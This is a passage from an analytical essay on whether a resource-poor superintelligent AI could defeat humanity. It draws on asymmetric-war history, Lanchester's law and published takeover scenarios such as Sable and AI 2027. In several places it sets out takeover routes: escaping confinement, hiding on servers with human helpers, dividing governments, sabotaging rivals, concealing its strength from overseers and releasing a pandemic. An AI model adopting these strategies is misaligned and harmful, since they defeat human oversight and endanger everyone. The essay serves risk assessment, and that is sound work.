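Italy did not recover in this way after its defeat at Adwa in Ethiopia on March 1, 1896. Emperor Menelik II brought at least 73,000 men against fewer than 18,000 on the Italian side. He had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europe, including Italy. The Italian brigades lost contact with one another during a night march through the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 of the Italian force died, and the Ethiopians captured nearly 3,900. Italy had to recognize Ethiopia's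 independence.

The Ethiopians had nearly closed the gap in weapons, but it had widened again by the time Italy invaded in the 1930s. At the battle of Amba Aradam, the Italian army had 170 aircraft, 280 field guns and 5,000 machine guns, while the Ethiopians had 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. The Ethiopians had slightly more men, but suffered about 18,000 casualties to Italy's 800.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

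The United States had ten times the population and armed forces of North Vietnam when it sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) divides the war into four overlapping contests. American bombing failed to change North Vietnam's aims. American troops won nearly all the pitched battles against regular units. Their sweeps against guerrillas failed, partly because heavy use of artillery and air strikes killed many civilians. A program of assassinations did break up much of the guerrillas' command.

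Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969. But the North did not give up, and the American public turned against a war that was lasting much longer than leaders had promised. The United States withdrew in 1973, and the North conquered South Vietnam two years later.

The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after a decade of fighting. American forces overthrew the Taliban government there in 2001 and stayed for almost 20 years, but the Taliban retook the country as the Americans left in 2021. In all three wars, the side with more money and better technology could win battles but could not make its opponents accept defeat.

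An AI that already had the better weapons might face the same difficulty with human resistance. Before that, it would be the poorer side and could copy the guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that supports them. An AI's equivalents would be hidden servers and human helpers. With these it might survive for years, but guerrillas usually win by persuading a foreign army to go home. Humanity could not withdraw in this way, so the AI would have to use the time to become stronger than its opponents.

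### Lanchester's square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated how much better a small force has to be to match a large one. He wanted to know how fleets of aircraft would fight, and he assumed that everyone on each side could fire at everyone on the other.

Suppose the first army has A soldiers, who each put *a* enemies out of action per minute, and the second has B soldiers, who each put *b* out of action per minute.

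1. The first army loses b × B soldiers a minute, and the second loses a × A.
2. The armies are equally strong if both lose the same fraction of their soldiers each minute, so that bB/A = aA/B.
3. Multiplying both sides by A × B gives bB² = aA².

An army's strength is the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger army fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. Lanchester gives the example of a machine gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. It takes 250 such gunners, rather than 63, to replace 1,000 riflemen, because each gunner draws four times as much fire as a rifleman would.

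| Outnumbered by | Advantage in quality needed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times |
| 10 to 1 | 100 times |
| 400,000 to 1 | 160 billion times |

The last row compares the hidden group of 20,000 AI workers with eight billion people. At those numbers, an open battle would be hopeless for a small AI, even if it were vastly more capable than any person.

Kitchener was outnumbered by at most about two to one, so he needed soldiers about four times as effective as the enemy's. The casualties suggest that he had a far larger advantage. Under Lanchester's law, aA² − bB² stays the same throughout a battle. If the Mahdists began with 50,000 men and lost 25,000, while Kitchener lost 450, then:

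a/b = (50,000² − 25,000²) / (25,800² − 25,350²) ≈ 80

If the Mahdists began with only 35,000 men, the British advantage in quality was about fiftyfold. Kitchener's army could therefore have matched one roughly seven to nine times its size. Even in one of the most one-sided battles on record, the advantage in quality was less than the hundredfold that an army outnumbered ten to one would need.

### When the law fails

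Most of the Mahdists never got close enough to use their weapons, so the battle did not really meet Lanchester's assumption. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2006) analyzes a fight in which a few advanced soldiers always have plenty of targets but the crowd opposing them cannot take advantage of its numbers. At least in the early stages, strength then depends on quality times numbers, rather than quality times the square of numbers. A tenfold advantage in quality could be enough against ten times as many opponents.

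Lanchester saw that a larger force can overcome better weapons by closing the distance. He imagined 100 machine gunners facing 1,200 riflemen at long range, where the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit. If the riflemen charge and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000. The Zulus closed the distance at Isandlwana, but the Mahdists could not at Omdurman.

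Dividing the enemy helps the smaller side even more. By Lanchester's law, an army of 50,000 can fight armies of 40,000 and 30,000 one after the other on equal terms, since 40² + 30² = 50². If the two combine first, they have nearly twice its strength. MacKay shows that a force's strength is divided by N if it is split into N equal parts that are fought one at a time. An army outnumbered ten to one would need only a tenfold advantage in quality if it could fight its enemy in ten equal parts, one after another.

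This is another reason for an AI to keep governments from acting together. People could use the same method against the AI by shutting down its data centers one by one before the copies in them could help each other.

Lanchester excludes small forces that are hidden or dug in, so his law has little bearing on ambushes. It also leaves out hostages, such as the Inca emperor through whom Pizarro gave orders. MacKay adds that the law fits even large conventional battles poorly, including the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. The law gives equally good reason to expect that a small AI would lose an open fight and that a clever one would avoid it.

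### How often the weaker side has won

Arreguín-Toft's count includes every type of outcome, so it is less selective than a list of famous victories. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have other commitments, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the Vietnam War, the ratio is 53 to 1 with allies included.

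In his 2005 book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft reports that the weaker side won 28.5% of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. Its share rose steadily:

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

These figures are strong evidence that the side with more people and soldiers doesn't always win. But they probably overstate how often the weaker side achieved its aims, because in the 2001 article Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as losses for the stronger side.

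The result also depends on when the wars were counted. Arreguín-Toft used his theory to explain how the United States had won in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002. The percentages in the book add up only if he counted that war as a victory for the stronger side, which few people would do now.

He attributes the results to strategy. When both sides fight each other's armies directly, or both attack the other's will to continue, the stronger side usually wins. When one side fights directly and the other doesn't, as with a regular army chasing guerrillas, the war drags on and the stronger side tends to give up. In the 2001 data, the weaker side won 24% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach and 63% of those in which they took different ones.

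This is a plausible account of many single wars, but it explains little of the trend. Wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the first period to 22.2% in the last. If the weaker side's success rate in each kind of war had stayed constant, that change would have raised its overall share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but the share rose by 39. The classification is also shaky. Only 22 wars count as opposite, and the article's appendix lists Vietnam as a war of matching approaches, while a footnote counts it as one of opposite approaches.

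The spread of modern small arms is another possible explanation, since it made countries harder to occupy. Arreguín-Toft mentions this theory and also the rise of nationalism, which may have made people more willing to die for independence.

His measure of strength leaves out technology, which is an important limitation for the dispute about AI. In some of the wars he studied, the "weak" side was the more modern one. Britain and France beat China in the Second Opium War of 1856–1860, and Japan beat China in 1894–1895. These wars are closer than Vietnam to the case of a capable AI with few resources, and they support the idea that quality can overcome size. But the winners gained treaties, money and some territory, and China kept its own government. None of the winners had to permanently disempower the whole Chinese population, as an AI would have to do to humanity.

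### From human wars to a war with an AI

Kokotajlo cautioned that his three examples of conquest do not prove anything about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, adds the Normans, who defeated the much larger kingdom of England in 1066 with a few thousand men at Hastings. It argues that a superintelligence with a similar edge in planning and coordination could also expand from a small base. But such examples show only that these victories are possible. One could as easily list defeats, such as those of the Italians at Adwa and the Egyptian army that the Mahdists destroyed in 1883. To estimate how often small, capable forces succeed, one would need to know about every attempt, including expeditions that starved before anyone recorded a battle. Arreguín-Toft's data also omit these, because he counts only wars averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

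Even a complete record would need adjusting, because a war with a superintelligence would differ from these wars in several ways.

Menelik's rifle purchases show that a threatened society can acquire its enemies' weapons. An AI victory would be less likely if people had time to build AI tools that stayed under their control. But Menelik needed years, and his rifles could not act against him on their own. People would have no equivalent of those rifles if the AI moved within months, or if the AI tools they relied on helped it.

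The historical record is too comforting because most conquerors wanted subjects, taxes or trade, and so had reasons to keep the defeated alive. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrilla war depends on that restraint, and the defenders suffer extremely heavy losses when the attacker wants to destroy the population. The Boers of South Africa chose to fight on as guerrillas in 1900 partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British then put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war. An AI would have even less reason for restraint once it no longer needed people to run its power stations.

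Humanity would also have more to lose than the United States did in Vietnam. The political scientist Andrew Mack, whose theory Arreguín-Toft criticizes, argued that big nations lose small wars because their survival is not at stake. People who understood they were fighting for their survival would be less likely to give up a long or expensive war. This makes an AI victory less likely than the weaker side's record suggests, but only if people recognize the danger while they can still respond.

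Finally, all the armies in these wars were human. Kitchener won at Omdurman because factories and a supply line had given him better weapons, not because his soldiers were cleverer than the Mahdists, who had beaten well-armed opponents before. The battle is therefore evidence of what an AI could do once it had such weapons, but little evidence of whether intelligence would enable it to acquire them. A superintelligence might be much better at acquiring them than any human general, but no war has involved so large a gap in intelligence.

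Some defenders of the claim therefore think other animals are a better comparison. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on LessWrong, argues that people would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees banded together and were as numerous as humans. The comparison does include a difference in intelligence that no war between humans could have, and people would win even if the chimpanzees made no mistakes.

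However, this comparison has the same gap as Bostrom's gorilla comparison, because the people in it are already armed. Chimpanzees also control nothing that people need to stay alive. A closer comparison for an AI with few resources would be a few unarmed people locked in an enclosure by chimpanzees who control their food. Their intelligence would be a great advantage, because they could plan together and deceive their guards. If they survived long enough, they might eventually escape and return with weapons.

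## What a detailed scenario can show

Someone who hears that the people in the chimpanzees' enclosure might escape will probably ask how. If the answer is that they would pick the lock, a critic can reply that the enclosure might not have one. That reply defeats the only escape route anyone described, even though the people may have ten others.

Defenders of the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity from limited resources complain that critics call the claim vague when it comes without a scenario and attack the details when it comes with one. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even if every path leads to the same outcome, a story about any one path may not convince readers, because they can easily find something implausible in it.

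Critics are often right that accounts of how a superintelligence would defeat humanity are vague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that people who discuss a sudden loss of control put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models. Its own model has only three stages: a superintelligence exists, it attacks, and humanity dies out. But critics who attack the details of a scenario are also partly right, because each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true.

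### Why detail persuades

People often find a story more believable when it has more details, although each detail is one more thing that has to happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and published a series of experiments on it in 1983.

In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Other students estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second event has to be less likely, because an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood. But the average estimate was 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

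Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group, mostly professional analysts, gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Yudkowsky, who much later helped write a detailed scenario himself, retold this experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asked readers how many details their favorite futurists add to their predictions.

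Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of people gave a higher figure for the narrower group. That fell to 31% when people first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when they thought of 100 actual men. A reader of a takeover story could estimate how likely each step is before judging the whole.

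Scenarios can also lead to the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Readers may therefore overrate any single story of an AI takeover and underrate the combined chance of all the others. But a takeover would also take many steps, and readers may underrate the many unlikely ways it could fail.

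### Steps and routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster requiring several conditions together can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If any one of several conditions would be enough to cause the disaster, then it is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even though each step is likely.

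Suppose an AI has 20 possible routes to victory, and each has only a 5% chance of working. If the routes are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one works.

But the routes may all depend on the same condition, such as the AI avoiding discovery for a year. If that condition has a 30% chance of being met, the total chance of success cannot exceed 30%, however many routes anyone adds, because they all fail in the other 70% of cases. The table shows how much this matters for 20 routes, each with a 5% chance in every row.

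| How the 20 routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together | 5% |
| All need one condition with a 30% chance, but are otherwise independent | 29% |
| Fully independent | 64% |
| No two would ever work in the same case | 100% |

In the second row, each route has a one-in-six chance of working when the condition holds, so the total is 0.3 × (1 − (5/6)^20).

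A long list of routes therefore proves little until someone explains how they are related. Some people say that an AI would have countless ways to win, and others see a problem with each one. Their real disagreement is over whether the routes could fail independently or share a weak point.

### Many routes to disaster

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala agrees with critics who object when a single scenario depends on a lot of details. He tries to avoid this problem with a table of many alternative routes, from which a reader can build different scenarios.

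He gives four examples. In the classic one, an AI improves itself, escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI until they depend on it. In a third, several weak AIs attack early, with little chance of success, because each is trying to act before a stronger rival does. In the fourth, an AI officially only advises a large company, but its advice makes the company so powerful that nobody can stop it.

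The adviser scenario gives a confined AI a way to gain power without talking its overseers into releasing it. Sotala points out that if the AI's advice had never been wrong, a company's employees might not risk their jobs by ignoring it. The AI would then control the company's resources while still confined.

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter Sotala was summarizing, also covers AIs that are not superintelligent but have the particular abilities a takeover requires.

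Sotala's table is less helpful for estimating how likely defeat is. Its main headings cover two levels of advantage, four sources of ability, three ways for the AI to become free to act, and one AI or several, which makes 48 combinations. In half of them, the AI gains only what he calls a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not necessarily to defeat humanity. In the other 24, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, so anything that reliably prevented an AI from overpowering everyone else would block all 24 at once.

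Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, reverses the argument by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers must solve alignment in time, and the company that builds the AI must recognize warning signs. He concedes that a world competent enough to meet one condition would probably meet others, so multiplying their probabilities would make survival look too unlikely. He remains pessimistic because he thinks the world is not very competent.

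titotal objected in a comment under Soares's post that it takes an AI's victory for granted and doesn't even state it as a premise. This is a serious gap, because most of the ways to ruin on Soares's list lead to defeat only if a hostile AI would beat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. That supports premise (1), that AI can greatly exceed human abilities, but Go gives both players the same resources. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) has a similar limitation. It argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed, would let AI quickly outperform people at science, which is still some way short of defeating them.

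### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell one story in detail, which Scott Alexander summarizes in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company trains an AI called Sable and runs it on all the company's chips at once to solve hard mathematics problems. During the run, Sable starts planning to escape. Copies of it later reach outside computers, acquire money, recruit human helpers, and secretly sabotage rival AI companies.

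Sable still needs people to maintain its data centers, so it causes a pandemic rather than killing everyone. People give it enormous computing power to search for cures, and let AI do the work of those who are ill. Eventually Sable has enough chips to work out how to become far more intelligent without changing its goals, and it makes itself a superintelligence. It also gains machines that can keep its infrastructure running without people, so it no longer needs humanity, and everyone dies.

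Yudkowsky and Soares say in *One Extinction Scenario*, another part of the supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction". They acknowledge that although each choice in it may seem plausible, a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They offer it to illustrate how their general arguments fit together, and say that their case depends on those arguments. They set it close to the present because that made it easier to write. A story set later would need many invented technologies, which would distract readers.

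The story was also written so that readers could follow events. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable could have become a superintelligence almost immediately, but that this would have felt less believable. It says the real future will probably be stranger and messier than any story, and calls this one "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

This is a reasonable use of fiction, but it means nobody should count Sable as additional evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the danger feels much more real to some people when they vividly imagine one path. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments show why a reader should distrust that feeling. Someone who becomes more confident after reading the story needs to name something they learned from it, such as a way around an obstacle that had seemed impassable.

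Alexander, who worked on a competing scenario, dislikes the story because Sable can become much cleverer simply by running on more chips at once, which he considers an extra assumption that the book does not justify. He thinks this assumption turns a world of many competing AIs that improve over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe this will happen, he argues, they should defend it directly, since it is their main disagreement with more moderate people.

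A video retelling of the story suggests that the plot does not need Sable to be one huge mind. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its retelling, the channel AI in Context explains that its Sable runs as many separate copies, like current language models. The story still ends in disaster. But the channel also chose the ending, so the retelling shows only that a writer can reach the same ending without that assumption, not that the ending would be just as likely.

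Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred different stories would be even more convincing. That depends on whether the writers all share the same view of what intelligence can do, because if that view were wrong, all their stories would be wrong.

### Stories that end well

Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who doubt their story to write an equally detailed one of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

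The challenge is useful because it makes critics state their own assumptions. Someone who says "we would just switch it off" also has a scenario in mind, and would have to explain who notices the AI, how they find all its copies, and what happens to the services that depend on the same computers as the AI.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develop this idea more carefully in *AI Survival Stories*. They argue that critics should have to explain how humanity survives, and they divide the possible explanations into four: powerful AI proves too hard to build, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is safe if any one of these works. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones fail puts the risk of destruction at one in 10,000. At 50% each, the risk is about 6%.

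Cappelen and colleagues treat both sides more equally, but their approach does not help settle who would win a conflict. They define an extremely powerful AI as one with the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so their analysis has no separate case for an AI that would lose. They also consider a period of a few thousand years. A steady risk of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to about 63% over 1,000 years, so it is much harder to argue for humanity's survival over that long than over a decade.

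Failing the challenge would not prove that humanity would lose. A detailed happy story is as unlikely to come true as a detailed unhappy one, because each added detail makes either story less likely. A critic can doubt that an AI would win without knowing how it would lose, just as someone can expect it to win without knowing how. When Yudkowsky and Soares call the AI in someone's story "unrealistically powerless", they are relying on their own answer to the question in dispute.

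Optimists who write their own scenarios face the same problem as the defenders. Kokotajlo has asked critics to do this, and when one did, he thanked the writer and said that the story became implausible in early 2028.

### Defenders who stand still

Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 as their best guess about the following years. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, stresses that it is only one conceivable future among many. In the version that ends badly, companies release a misaligned AI for ordinary commercial reasons, and it gradually gains control of the economy. It covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

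Many critics said that AI would not improve as quickly as the AI 2027 scenario describes. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts that pace for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027*. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while other people's defenses stay roughly as they are now, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

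This is a much stronger criticism than calling a detail far-fetched, because it shows that the story's own assumptions are inconsistent. It also doesn't depend on a particular forecast of AI progress. The faster technology improves, the more the defenders should be able to do.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, early warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

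He makes a similar argument about software. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not write code without serious security flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than in the scenario. If they could, defenders with similar systems could protect the computers that keep people alive.

The defenses could also share a weak point, just as the AI's routes could. An AI that took over the computers controlling them might disable them all at once. Buterin therefore sets three conditions for the defenses to work. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security. It must not be able to hack everyone's defenses immediately, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks people could meet these conditions, but admits that he is more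 optimistic about computer security than most experts.

He accepts that a war with such an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* objects that deterrence requires opponents of roughly comparable power. If the survivors of a failed attack could do little to the AI, the prospect of leaving some alive would hardly deter it.

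Buterin's argument therefore depends on other people having AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's and remains on their side. He says that defense becomes unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead.

### A plan people can understand

Many readers reject takeover stories because they involve technology that nobody has built. In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to show that the AI would win without such technology. He imagined a superintelligence loose on the internet that could think much faster than people and copy itself, but could not improve its own design or invent anything fundamentally new. Its plan also had to be simple and one that a person could follow.

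The plan was for the AI to earn money, pay people to do things, prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence and keep accumulating power. Its human allies would then take control of governments for it. Finally, it would automate the infrastructure it needed and kill everyone. Mowshowitz divided this into ten steps and asked his followers on Twitter whether each would work if the earlier ones had worked.

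Most of the followers Mowshowitz polled agreed that the AI could make money and hire people. On whether it could stop rivals, 43.7% said yes and 48.6% said no. Asked about the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI would probably win and 49.1% thought it probably would not. Mowshowitz warned that his followers were not typical of the public.

He noticed that multiplying the answers for the ten steps would give the AI a much smaller chance than people gave the whole plan. This is probably because largely the same people doubted many of the steps, as they did not believe the AI was so capable.

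The chances of completing each step in a plan may depend on a shared cause, such as how capable the AI is. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the AI is equally likely to be strong enough to complete each one 98% of the time or weaker and able to complete each one only 62% of the time. If we don't know which is true, each step considered alone has an 80% chance of success. The whole plan has about a 41% chance of working, rather than the 11% it would have if the steps were independent, because a strong AI would usually complete all ten. A story with many steps can therefore be more likely than it looks. Similarly, a long list of alternative routes is less likely to succeed if they share a weakness.

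Mowshowitz, who supports the claim, concluded that preventing rivals was the only step people really disagreed about. If the AI could not do it, he wrote, the other superintelligences could fight back and the contest would be fair. Buterin, a critic of the claim, reached almost the same conclusion, since his hopes depend on people having AI of comparable strength. Both thus treat the absence of comparable rivals as a condition for the AI's success, and most of the AI's routes depend on that condition.

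An AI with few resources would find this condition hard to meet, because it would have to sabotage much richer companies without being caught or persuade governments to stop them.

The restricted plan also raises a question that more exotic stories don't: if people can understand it, why hasn't anyone carried it out? Mowshowitz answers that humans lack the skill and time, find it hard to coordinate and fear retaliation, and that a superintelligence would have much less trouble with all of these. This is plausible, but he admits he is puzzled that people don't exploit the world's weaknesses more often. One reader replied that anyone whose picture of the world doesn't explain this should be careful about drawing conclusions from it.

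He also worried that making the AI weak enough to be believable might have encouraged people to imagine a film in which human underdogs win.

### Why a story cannot supply a probability

A scenario can refute the claim that an AI could not possibly win, provided that every step in it is possible. Mowshowitz's plan is more useful here than Sable's because it does not depend on inventions that may turn out to be impossible. Such a scenario can't refute the view that an AI might win but is unlikely to.

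To work out the probability of defeat, one would need to know what share of all possible paths end in defeat, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Authors often choose paths that are dramatic or easy to explain, so even a large collection of scenarios isn't a fair sample. Nobody knows how many paths are missing or how the known ones are related. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that evidence for particular failures does not establish a probability of extinction. It also warns against combining different pathways into one equation just because they can interact.

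Some researchers still regard scenarios as a necessary first step. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts need systematic ways of imagining disasters before they can estimate the risks, because nobody knows how large or frequent the losses would be. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses a scenario to bring out arguments and counterarguments, and says he does not intend it to convince anyone.

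Nielsen thinks thoughtful people disagree about superintelligence partly because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced, and all of them are reasoning from very simple models. He compares this to climate science in the early 20th century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström came to opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists then spent decades improving them and making observations before reaching a consensus.

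## Can the claim be tested?

Climate scientists could eventually settle their dispute by measuring the climate. Nobody can observe the outcome of a war with a superintelligence until one happens, and by then the answer might come too late to be useful. Some critics conclude that the claim is not scientific.

### Predictions about weaker systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems. They write that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable".

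The best reason to ask for a pathway is that it gives people something to test. Describing one means naming particular steps, such as earning money or avoiding detection, and people can test how well current AI systems do them. Someone who says only that a superintelligence would find a way can dismiss any criticism, because however many routes fail, there may be others nobody has thought of.

Most of the essay is about what AIs would want. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of helpful chatbots to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. This comparison addresses whether an AI would attack people, and someone who accepts it can still believe that an attack would succeed.

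They argue that AIs will pass through a long middle range of power. Microsoft is in that range now, because nobody could easily switch it off and it couldn't easily take over the world. AIs at a similar level could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people could use that time to notice and fix problems. For example, OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

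In this argument, Barnett and colleagues dispute premise (4), that humans would not stop the AI in time. They do not deny that a strong enough AI would win. They illustrate the argument with people who use genetic engineering to make their descendants cleverer over many generations, and they accept that these descendants could eventually "defeat all the unenhanced humans easily".

Microsoft is also easier to watch than an AI might be, because it publishes accounts and its employees can talk to regulators. An AI that knew it would lose an open fight would have good reason to look weaker than it was, so people might see few of the problems they were supposed to fix. A longer middle range would also give developers more chances to correct their mistakes. If they release a new model every three months, they get 20 chances in a middle range of five years, but only two in a middle range of six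 months.

In a passage Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they do not explain why there should be such a clean break between the two regimes. He suspects they expect machine intelligence to advance sharply after some threshold, as human intelligence did when it surpassed that of chimpanzees.

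Their reply has some force even without a sharp advance. There would still be a first AI that could win, and people would have run all their earlier tests on AIs that couldn't. But if progress is gradual, that AI will differ only slightly from the last one tested, so the earlier results are more likely to apply to it.

### Evidence about a contest nobody has held

People can have good evidence for a claim about something they have never seen. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years because they have tested the physics on many other stars. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues similarly that if the nature of a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence for them.

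This kind of argument needs well-tested premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Some of the premises about superintelligence have already faced tests they could have failed. If chess programs still couldn't beat grandmasters after giving up a knight, and AI forecasters were still far behind the best humans, premises (1) and (2) would look weaker.

Predicting the outcome of a war from these results is much less secure than the astronomers' inference from other stars to the Sun. The same physics governs all stars, but nobody has a theory for estimating the chance of overthrowing governments from a score in handicap chess. A defender of the claim can therefore claim some evidence for its premises, but has to argue separately that this evidence applies to a conflict with humanity.

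Defenders also say that waiting for direct evidence is unsafe, because the first clear test might be the defeat itself. The Washington Post called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on how people assess risks in public. Any disaster that has never happened is hypothetical in this sense, and engineers do not wait for a reactor to melt down before asking whether it could. A one in 1,000 chance of losing everything might justify great expense on precautions, but the need for precautions does not make an AI victory more likely.

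### Nielsen's paradoxes

Even if the danger is real, someone defending the claim may be unable to tell critics how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the case hard to argue.

Nielsen argues that a fully convincing account of how an AI could defeat humanity would be dangerous to publish. He imagines someone who warns that an AI might discover a cheap way to make antimatter bombs. Working instructions for such a bomb would be far more persuasive than the warning, but they would also create the danger. He sympathizes with an investor who complained that pessimists never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, but he thinks their vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

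This is a good excuse for not publishing a pathway, but it gives readers no reason to believe the defender has one. A government could ask a few trusted specialists to examine a pathway in private and report only whether it would work. The excuse also doesn't cover much of a takeover, because much of it has nothing to do with designing weapons. Mowshowitz's ten-step plan, for example, contained no dangerous instructions.

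A strong enough argument may also prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone around 1940 had convincingly shown that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. A successful warning can therefore look like a false alarm. For a fair test, forecasters need to say what they expect if people do nothing, and anyone who later checks the forecast needs to ask whether people acted on it.

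A pathway that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to think up, though it may take superhuman intelligence to carry out. For example, anyone can understand a plan to recruit thousands of helpers around the world without alerting the police, but it might take a superintelligence to manage it. A pathway written by a human can therefore show that familiar methods would be enough for a sufficiently skilled AI, but not what unfamiliar methods the AI might find.

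Nielsen points out that these obstacles would exist whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. They explain why defenders of the claim might lack a convincing pathway, but they are not evidence that one exists.

### Checking pathways one at a time

Researchers can examine pathways safely by describing them in general terms and looking for what would block them. Vermeer led a study of this kind at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill people, and they counted only the death of everyone as extinction.

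| Threat | The team's judgment | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would probably survive | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Deliberately spread disease | A plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat | People could move as far as the poles |
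| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Could leave nowhere for people to live | The AI would need large-scale industry and would have to evade international monitoring |

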